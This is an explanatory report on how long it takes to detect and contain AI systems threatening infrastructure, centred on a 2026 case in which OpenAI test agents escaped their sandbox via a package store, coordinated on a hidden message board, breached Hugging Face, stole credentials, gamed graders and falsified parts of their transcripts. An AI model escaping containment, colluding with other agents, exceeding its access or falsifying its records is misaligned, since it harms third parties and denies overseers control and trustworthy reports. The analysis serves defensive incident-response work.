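# Response times for stopping an AI system that threatens critical infrastructure and supply chains

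## What has to happen before such a system is stopped

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, transport, communications, hospitals and payments. Computers run nearly all of them, and AI systems have become good at breaking into computers. If an AI system took control of a power grid or a freight network, the harm would depend partly on what it did and partly on how long people took to stop it. The response time runs from the AI system's first harmful action to containment, when it can no longer act or spread, though copies of it may remain.

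Nobody has documented an AI system seizing a power grid or a national logistics network, so nobody has timed a response to one. Some of the available figures were measured in smaller incidents and laboratory tests. Others come from analogies with ordinary cyberattacks and emergencies, or from hypothetical scenarios.

### The control of infrastructure and logistics

A water or power company typically runs two kinds of computer network. The office network carries email, billing and maintenance schedules. The other connects operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, switches and cranes. Small industrial computers read the sensors and drive the motors, while larger ones in a control room display the state of the plant and pass on the operators' commands.

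Operators try to keep the office network separate from the network that controls equipment, a practice called segmentation, so that an intruder in the email system cannot reach a pump. The separation is rarely complete, because managers want to see production data from their office computers, manufacturers want to service their equipment remotely, and on-call engineers want to log in from home, all of which require connections. The equipment is also often old, and because it runs continuously, operators have few chances to test or update it.

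*SoK*, a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), lists the assumptions engineers made when securing such plants: machines behave within known bounds, networks stay segmented, procedures stay stable and decisions are made at human speed. It argues that AI strains all of these, whether or not attackers are using it. Operators now install AI systems themselves, and staff sometimes use them without approval or any record. Responders may therefore have to stop a system that has legitimate permissions and that the plant relies on.

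In logistics, each step depends on records that software produced in an earlier step. To deliver a container of medicines, a purchasing system issues the order, a warehouse system locates the goods, a routing program picks the carriers, the port's software assigns the container a place in the stack and a collection time, and a customs system has to issue a release before the container may leave. An intruder who corrupts those records can strand the container without tampering with any cranes. The medicines are undamaged, but nobody can find them or nobody may legally move them. Much of this software runs on ordinary office computers and cloud services, so the barrier between office network and operational technology protects less of a freight network than of a power station.

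### Three kinds of case

A *hostile AI system* does harm because a state, group or person directs it. Governments can threaten, arrest or bargain with the people behind it, but those people can start again with another AI system after responders have contained the first.

A *misaligned AI system* pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, so there is no person behind its actions to deter. But it may still be running on the computers of a company that wants to help, in which case the company can switch it off.

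An *accidental failure* occurs when automated systems, each working more or less as designed, interact badly. For example, ordering programs might treat one another's purchases as signs of a shortage and buy more until the warehouses are empty. There is no opponent, and the failure ends when someone disconnects the programs from one another.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases his response plan on a similar division. The plan covers loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which engineers install in advance and which trip automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For an AI system that intentionally undermines human control, he recommends escalating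 through measures that people authorise deliberately and keep in place until they have verified the result. The mildest measures are closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. Stronger ones include shutting down networks and cutting off computing power. The most extreme is shutting down critical infrastructure itself, including power, which would have catastrophic side effects that governments would accept only to prevent something worse. He separates the two approaches because an adversary, unlike an accident, adapts to what responders do.

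An AI system acting on a foreign state's orders doesn't fit neatly into his scheme, because somebody controls it. It needs a separate category, since diplomacy and military force become options for stopping it.

The harder problem is that responders do not know at first which case they have. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a grid operator uses a supplier's AI assistant for advice and an adversary has tampered with the material the assistant draws on. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, an operator under time pressure accepts it, and other tools then reuse the same wrong information. From the control room, this would look like human error or a software fault. A quick reset is the right response to an accident, but here it would give the adversary another try. Cutting the suspect system off until somebody understands the cause is tolerable in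 all three cases, though in an accident it prolongs the outage needlessly.

Better AI training would not eliminate accidental cases either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to occur occasionally even if developers solved misalignment.

### The stages and their sum

Response time is the sum of four stages:

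response time = detection + attribution + decision + containment

Detection lasts from the first harmful action until someone notices a problem. Attribution lasts from then until responders know, well enough to act, who or what is causing it. The decision stage ends when someone with the necessary authority orders a countermeasure, and containment ends when the AI system can no longer act or spread.

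Other schemes divide the sequence differently. Gruetzemacher's goes from detection to verification, response and recovery, much like the standard American guide for handling computer incidents. It has no separate step for the decision, but it should, because an engineer may know within minutes that a regional network should be shut down and have no authority to do it. Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI in infrastructure by, among other things, the delay from detection to containment. This measure is useful to an operator, but it leaves out everything before detection, so a plant could score well even after months of unnoticed harm.

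Security firms often publish another figure, dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected. It differs from the detection stage because it includes time before the intruder does any damage. If defenders find an intruder after six months and shut it out before it does damage, the dwell time is six months and the response time is zero.

Adding the stages together gives the elapsed time only if each begins when the previous one ends, but in real responses they can overlap. Officials can start weighing a shutdown while analysts are still looking for the cause, and a plant manager can disconnect a supplier's remote access on suspicion alone. When stages overlap, each counts only for the time it adds. An automatic cut-off, which halts a system when a preset limit is crossed, merges detection, decision and containment into one event and leaves attribution for afterwards.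 Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen too fast for people to decide on a response, and for those a cut-off may be the only measure that works in time. Detection is hard to eliminate as a source of delay because people cannot respond until someone or something has noticed the problem, but they can prepare, for instance by agreeing beforehand who may order which actions.

The sum excludes removal (eliminating every working copy and foothold of the AI system) and restoration (bringing the service back to normal). Gruetzemacher treats removal as a separate step, arguing that lifting containment without it recreates the situation before containment. He expects removal to be easy after an accident, where disabling one coordinating mechanism may be enough, and possibly very hard against an adversary that has left dormant copies on scattered devices. Restoration is timed separately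 because containment can itself cause the outage. A utility that disconnects its control computers within an hour has a response time of one hour, but its customers may still be without water the following week. Restoration can start before removal is finished if staff run the equipment by hand (manual fallback) while the search for copies continues.

It is hard to tell from the total alone what to improve. In an invented example, an AI system corrupts the delivery records at each of three pharmaceutical wholesalers, and each has 200 failed deliveries an hour until somebody contains the system. Each wholesaler needs 72 hours to contain it.

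| | Slow to notice | Slow to authorise | Slow to disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (hours) | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Attribution (hours) | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Decision (hours) | 2 | 54 | 10 |
| Containment (hours) | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| Response time (hours) | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Failed deliveries | 14,400 | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Deliveries saved by halving detection | 6,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Deliveries saved by halving decision | 200 | 5,400 | 1,000 |
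| Deliveries saved by halving containment | 400 | 600 | 5,000 |

At a constant rate of harm, each hour saved at any stage saves 200 deliveries, but the two wholesalers lost most of their time at different stages. Better monitoring would save 6,000 deliveries at the one that was slow to notice and 200 at the one that was slow to authorise. The second company could also gain by overlapping stages. If its managers had begun seeking authority at the moment of detection, the ten hours of attribution would have run during the 54 hours of decision, and the total would have been 62 hours. The constant rate is a simplification. When an AI system copies itself, late detection also makes containment take longer, so delay in the early hours does the most harm.

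### What AI systems can do against infrastructure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can attack "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from a first survey of a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a model from the American company Anthropic became the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, also Anthropic's.

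AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", bears more directly on infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office-computing part, so the attempt was not much of a test of its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

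With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try more than once. If the true rate is 30% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%.

Those five attempts might well set off alarms at a real company, but the test ranges represent small networks without active defenders or defensive software. The AI system also starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for triggering an alert. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests give almost no information about how long detection and containment take, because nobody in them is trying to do either.

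Test conditions can also differ from what an ordinary customer gets. In a July 2026 exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times. The testers had switched off some safety filters and left the open internet accessible. During the exercise, AI agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools) took steps that nobody had told them to take.

The rate of progress is easier to establish than the present level of capability. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The tasks are narrow, and only six take eight hours or more. The newest models solve nearly all of those, so the tasks leave little room to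 measure further progress. AISI presents the trend as a description of the past, not a forecast. If the 4.7-month doubling time did hold, AI systems would be able to handle tasks about thirty times as long by the time a utility finished a two-year replacement of its controllers.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model that the company places at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The security firm Irregular also tested the model and found that it could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) records no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The model scored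 52% for evasion, barely above the 51% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which is mildly good news for detection.

A developer can withdraw access to a closed model, but not to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. It cautions that this finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in cyber performance.

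### The dispute over feasibility

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that an AI system could take over a grid. Physical equipment varies from site to site. Two pumping stations in the same county may have controllers from different makers, installed decades apart, with wiring that only the local engineers understand. An AI system that can break into a station's computers may therefore still not know which valve to close. Much equipment also has protection that does not depend on software. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the control computer sends, and a mechanical overspeed trip shuts down a turbine that spins too fast.

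RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which compared participants with and without AI tools, gives the sceptics some support. For complete attacks, the differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant. But the study measured how much 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, helped humans, so it has little bearing on what a 2026 model does alone.

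The argument from specialist knowledge has held up worst. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models in a campaign against Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. In January the utility's office network suffered what Smart Water Magazine, citing the industrial-security firm Dragos, calls a "significant compromise". The attacker then tried to break into the operational technology but failed. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* identifies Anthropic's Claude as the main technical executor. A Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI had nonetheless recognised the industrial systems and begun working out routes to them "without prior ICS/OT specific context", meaning it had not been taught anything about industrial control. A person directed the attack, so the case is evidence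 about the AI's knowledge but hardly any about its autonomy.

Laboratory work also suggests that AI can make attacks on infrastructure faster and easier, but that it still struggles without human guidance. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attackers against a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant so that they could improve its defences. PNNL (2026) reports that they completed an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, when it would otherwise have taken weeks. A human guided the process. In September 2026 the security firm Forescout used Claude in a test attack on industrial controllers. It concluded, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that AI lowers the barrier to such attacks but that significant hurdles remain without human guidance.

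Variety among sites is a better argument, at least against a simultaneous attack on many of them, but it is weakening as companies adopt the same software. Thapa and colleagues point out that shared AI models and suppliers can expose otherwise independent organisations to a single failure. Variety also hampers responders, who have to inspect and repair each site differently.

Mechanical protection limits damage to equipment but does not prevent outages, so this point, the sceptics' strongest, shows less than they suppose. A turbine that trips stops producing electricity but does not destroy itself, and restoring it may take hours, whereas recovering from a wrecked turbine may take months. In logistics, mechanical protection prevents almost nothing, because corrupted orders and customs records involve no pressure or speed for a valve or a trip to limit.

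The disagreement is largely about what "takeover" means. No one has demonstrated that an AI system acting alone can do lasting physical destruction to many defended plants, and the tests of 2026 do not come close. An AI system backed by a competent human, and perhaps one acting alone, now looks able to interrupt services through weakly defended networks. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, takes a more worried view in the trade magazine POWER. In 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and compromised several companies, and he regards these incidents as near-misses for infrastructure. He says attackers need minutes to exploit a flaw and operators need months to recover. He gives no source for either figure, and they measure different things, the use of a single flaw and the repair of a whole company. Only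 the second figure concerns defenders, and it combines detection, which is part of the response time, with recovery, which mostly comes after it.

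## How long it took to stop escaped AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, in one of the near-misses that Simonovich had in mind, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public download. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI realised a week later that the agents were its own. Both companies have published timelines, exact to the minute in places, so most of the delays are measured rather than estimated, though each company reported its own times.

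### From the first signals to the disclosure

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do at their best. It had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. But the agents needed to install tools, so they could still reach an internal store of software packages, which could fetch packages from outside.

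In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the trouble back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the store. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. On 26 May agents used the store to reach the internet. That evening agents also wrote files to Hugging Face, using access keys that its customers had left exposed. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July attack.

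A month later, on 26 June, agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, noticed the message board and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the store and brought it down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders opened a security incident, found the takeover and took the store offline. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post for general readers, lists the rebuilding under 8 July, after the evaluations resumed, but the technical report's time is more precise and probably right.

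The rebuilt store kept the agents off the internet for less than 47 hours. They got back online at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

Published accounts disagree about when the attack began. The first of 17,613 recovered actions in the replay accompanying Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* is at 02:28 on 9 July, and Fortune (2026) also dates the attack from that day. The Decoder dates the escape from the test environment to 9 July, while OpenAI dates it to 8 July. The start time differs by 26 hours depending on which date is used.

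Before entering Hugging Face, the agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, they had full control of the application from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI records their first commands there at 08:30 and full control at 11:34. The earlier time is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face worked from logs it had recovered from the application.

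The agents reached Hugging Face's own production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when one of its machines returned confidential settings to them. They ran their first command there at 16:07. By OpenAI's count, they then took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. About two thirds of the recovered actions took place that weekend, according to noze's daily totals. Most of the actions failed, but the agents could try so many that the failures hardly slowed them.

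Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, and the last recovered action was at 14:14 that day. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. The technical report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

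At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the package store. The alert concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found some stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because it knew its intruder had taken them. It also told OpenAI that it had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

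OpenAI (2026) wrote in that first statement that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems but misleading about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI recognised only by comparing information with the victim.

### The length of each stage

The table divides the delay into the stages of response time. For OpenAI, it uses two starting points, which are the signals of 26 May and the first action that Hugging Face recovered on 9 July. Attribution and decision share a row because the published times do not separate them.

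| Stage | OpenAI, from 26 May | OpenAI, from 9 July | Hugging Face, from 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | almost none | 10 days 10 hours | no exact time published |
| Attribution and decision | 54 days | 6 hours | no exact time published |
| Containment | up to 30 hours | up to 30 hours | complete by 13 July, 14:14 |
| Response time | about 55 days | about 11 days | 4 days 12 hours |

Counted from May, OpenAI detected the problem quickly. An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access at around the time they occurred, but the response was delayed because nobody with the authority to act understood what the team had seen. Detection looks slow when counted from 9 July, since it took more than ten days to get an alert. OpenAI began stopping the test runs less than six hours after that alert.

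The fairest measure of how long OpenAI took to respond to this particular system probably starts on 26 June, when an agent running on the model that did most of the damage helped to take over the package store. Responders began stopping the runs on 19 July, just under 23 days later. Detection and attribution together took about a day of that, and most of the rest followed from the advice of 27 June to let the run continue. Counting from 9 July starts too late, because the takeover had already happened. Counting from May gives 55 days, which is too long because the model was not yet in training. Willison dates the start of its training to 11 June. The 55 days measure how long OpenAI tolerated a fault that some of its staff knew about.

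The length of containment also depends on what counts as containment. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, 11 days after 9 July, but the model was still working elsewhere in the company. Staff reported that all work involving that family of models had been shut down by 23 July. OpenAI stopped the remaining training and use of the model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. If containment means that no copy of the model can act, it took 20 days, even though OpenAI was looking for its own model on its own computers.

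Hugging Face's response time should not be counted from 9 July, because it could not have noticed agents on somebody else's machine. The agents took their last action 57 hours and 36 minutes after entering its production systems. Hugging Face has not published the time of detection, but its disclosure on the Thursday placed the detection "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, staff detected the intrusion and ended it within about 14 hours.

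Hugging Face had therefore contained the attack almost six days before OpenAI's monitoring raised its alarm, and about a week before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Hugging Face lost no time identifying the attacker, because it could cancel the stolen credentials without knowing who was behind them. Many infrastructure operators will also be able to shut out an intruder without knowing who it is.

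But shutting the agents out of Hugging Face did not stop them. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and only OpenAI could switch them off. For three days after OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, neither company realised the agents were OpenAI's, although Hugging Face held evidence that pointed to it. A faster exchange of technical evidence might have spared OpenAI the worst of what happened on 19 July.

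Not knowing the source of an attack also carries a political risk. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. Security expert Bruce Schneier suggests in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. If someone had guessed between 16 and 20 July that a Chinese company's model was responsible, nobody could have refuted it quickly.

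### Why people missed the signals

OpenAI's staff received at least three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. The first reached an internal team in late May. The second was the alert of 27 June, which on-call staff diagnosed correctly. The third was the outage of 4 July. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at that point that the message board existed, or did not understand the significance of agents communicating. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

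A likely reason is that the behaviour did not look like an attack. ExploitGym is designed to make models attack software, so an alert about an agent probing a network during the test has an obvious innocent explanation. Security staff look for outside intruders, and researchers are used to models cheating on tests. OpenAI now writes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is drawing up rules on who must be told and who may stop a run.

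The repair of 5 and 6 July treated the store as a broken server. Responders cancelled the agents' credentials, removed a password that many test runs had shared, and closed the routes that the agents had used. Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board, though only as a side effect. They left three other things as they were:

- The agents could still reach the store, and the store could still reach the internet.
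- OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those tasks stayed in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from that group.
- The main model had trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent over one of the training runs behind it.

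The last of these matters most for other responders. Patching a server closes one route, but the model has still learned to look for routes. After an ordinary intrusion, closing the route at least forces the intruder to start again. Here, OpenAI closed the route and a day later ran the same kind of agents in nearly the same environment.

Earlier agents had also stored keys and code, which agents running on a different internal model found on 19 July and used to regain administrator control of the store. OpenAI had not yet looked for leftover keys and code because it did not know that the July attack had happened.

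Hugging Face missed signals too. According to its disclosure, an AI-assisted system spotted the compromise by connecting separate warnings. But according to noze's summary of the fuller timeline of 27 July, several security tools produced warnings, nobody raised their priority, and the warnings were not connected while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the warnings late. Hugging Face announced improvements that included alerts reaching a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends. That may be chance, but agents work through weekends, when most security teams have fewer people on duty.

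On 19 July, responders first tried to halt the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Agents did some of their most serious damage to OpenAI in that interval. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and took full control of the machine that held them. At 17:34 they solved the test task they had been working on, and responders began stopping the runs three minutes later.

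OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, in all tests and training runs where its stronger models use tools. It already had such monitors in July but had not applied them to these tests. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most severe alerts, they must then pause the activity unless they show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both limits are met, the time from flag to pause falls to about an hour.

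The claim about the extra day deserves some doubt. Before making the comparison, OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to catch the behaviour seen in this incident, so the test was easy. Also, staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The new rule on pausing makes stopping the default when people are unsure, so it would have been more likely than the new monitor to change that outcome.

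### Reading the logs with an AI model

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, too many to review by hand, so it used AI agents to work out the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours, compared with days using the usual methods. That estimate is plausible but unverified, because the company has not published start and finish times.

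Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it. According to noze, these models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log in-house. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models.

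The model was especially useful for decoding the agents' traffic, much of which they had scrambled. A simple search of the logs, noze reports, recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually found, so a defender who stopped there would have left the rest valid.

None of this did much to shorten the 57 hours. AI helped raise the alarm, but the log analysis mainly established what the intruder had done, which helps with removing the intruder and telling customers whether they are safe. An electricity company that wanted the same help would need a suitable model approved and installed before an incident, on machines it could still trust during one.

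### The outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research, two American non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, sent three people to OpenAI for six days in late July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The three had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They could not read all of this, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

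They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. Within about two and a half days, hundreds were taking part in one attack. A minority refused, and one agent described the activity as "clearly unethical" in its recorded reasoning, but these refusals did not stop the others.

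Both companies initially said the agents had tried to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

Agent activity fell sharply early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut access, because many agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many ended together. Hugging Face therefore faced fewer active agents on 13 July. The end of those runs at OpenAI may partly explain why containment was quick, and it might otherwise have taken longer.

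The independent investigators had a narrow remit that excluded the signals from May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' conduct, but the only account of why OpenAI took until 19 July to notice is the company's own.

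Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as if the agents had run a different command. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts. Either way, investigators of a future incident should not take an agent's own record of its actions as proof.

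### Delays across the connected intrusions

The agents broke into several systems in these weeks, and the delays varied from one system to another. The unnamed storage service in the table is an outside company. The agents used someone else's account there to store stolen data and tools.

| System | First known access | First alert or discovery | Action to stop it | Access to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
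| OpenAI's package store, June | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June | 5 July | about 9 days |
| Account at a storage service | 9 July, 18:59 | 19–20 July | 19–20 July | 10–11 days |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | by 13 July | 13 July, by 14:14 | 2.4 days |
| OpenAI's package store and cluster, July | 13 July, 08:46 | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 6.4 days |

Hugging Face had the shortest delay, although it faced hundreds of agents and did not know what they were. Unlike OpenAI, it could not mistake the activity for a legitimate test. The storage account case took longest, and it came to light only because OpenAI was investigating something else. It was also the least conspicuous case, since the agents logged in with valid credentials and did no visible harm to the service. All four delays are short compared with the months that human intruders have sometimes spent in networks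 before anyone noticed, but these agents still had days before they were stopped, even though their activity was much easier to notice.

Notifying others added further delay. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack three days after containing it and five days after the agents entered its production systems. OpenAI told the maker of the package store about the June flaw on 6 July, ten days after agents first exploited it. It told Hugging Face of its suspicions on 20 July, within about a day of its own alert. The signals of 26 May did not become public until the Black Hat talk on 5 August, 71 days later. Other laboratories running similar tests could have used that warning in June.

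### How far the delays apply to infrastructure

The agents were pursuing a test score. They had no plan to hold Hugging Face's systems or keep anyone else out, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. An AI system trying to keep control of a freight network would have reason to hide its activity and prepare for losing access, so it would probably take longer both to detect and to contain.

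The victims were also unusually well placed to respond. Hugging Face has engineers who understand AI agents, spare computing power to run a large model, and systems that it can isolate and rebuild without causing a blackout. OpenAI could take its package store offline within hours because only its own researchers depended on it. Neither case involved operational technology. A water company that suspects its control computers are compromised has to consider how disconnecting them would affect the water, so the decision stage, which took OpenAI less than six hours on 19 July, could take much longer.

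OpenAI also held the only known copies of the model and wanted to stop the agents. If the model had been open-weight or its developer had been unwilling to stop them, Hugging Face could have protected itself just as fast, but the agents could still have attacked someone else.

An attack on infrastructure may be noticed sooner than data theft. Stealing data can leave the original in place, and the agents spent 57 hours inside Hugging Face's production systems without interrupting service to customers. A stopped pump or a missing container produces complaints within hours. Operators would then know that something was wrong, though not that an AI system was the cause.

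## Detecting the system

Operators want to find an intruder while it is still exploring the network, because by the time customers complain, the harm has begun. A warning can come from network monitoring software, the physical equipment, an outsider, or the company that developed the AI model, but each of these sources misses some intrusions.

### Where a warning can come from

Monitoring software records which machines exchange data and raises an alert when the traffic departs from its usual pattern. This should work well for operational technology, because controllers repeat the same few exchanges all day and a new one stands out. But the software can only monitor places where someone has installed a sensor. SANS, an American company that sells security training, surveyed industrial sites in 2026, and only 13% of respondents claimed a full view of both their office and industrial networks,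 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Missing records can also hamper the investigation after an alert. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026), citing Dragos, describes an intrusion at an American utility in May 2025. Responders had so few records from the neighbouring networks that they could not tell whether the intruders had moved towards the operational technology.

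An intruder who logs in as a real employee and uses only software already on the system, which security specialists call "living off the land", is also hard to detect. The hacking group Salt Typhoon stayed in US National Guard networks for nearly a year, according to ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*. An AI system that the operator installed would be even harder to detect, because it has its own login and a legitimate reason to access the equipment. In a separate SANS survey, 26% of the AI systems in use at industrial sites could send data or commands back to control systems, and staff did not know whether another 26% could, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026).

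Monitoring teams vary widely in how much they detect. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes tests at two infrastructure organisations, in which staff from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, posed as attackers. At one, they took over several workstations and spread to other systems without the security team noticing. At the other, the team detected and isolated the first attempt. The testers then had to start from a position inside the network, and the team detected some of that activity too. Both organisations had asked for the test, so they were probably more careful than average.

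Physical signs reveal some of what network monitoring misses, because a tank overflows no matter who opened the valve. But they appear late, since an intruder who is only copying passwords and wiring diagrams doesn't change any pressure or temperature. The equivalent in logistics is a stock count, which reveals corrupted records only when someone checks them against the goods in the warehouse.

Some operators who are confident of detecting a breach still rely on physical signs. In Tosi's survey of 100 US oil and gas operators, *Oil and Gas Operators Are Confident They Can Detect a Cyberattack* (2026), 87% were confident of detecting a breach of their operational technology within 24 hours. Asked why, 51% pointed to office security tools that they said covered little of the industrial traffic, and 27% to a technician noticing that something was wrong. Only 16% cited continuous monitoring of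 the operational technology. Tosi sells security for industrial networks, so it benefits from showing a gap between operators' confidence and their ability to detect a breach.

Victims often learn of an intrusion from somebody else. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14% (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). The attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases, where criminals lock up data and demand payment, but an AI system that is not seeking a ransom has no reason to announce itself.

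Outsiders such as police and intelligence agencies can see that the same intruder has attacked many victims, which no single victim can see. But they need enough staff to look for the intruder and telephone the victims. Former officials and industry leaders fear that CISA no longer has the capacity to help infrastructure operators prepare for AI-driven attacks, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

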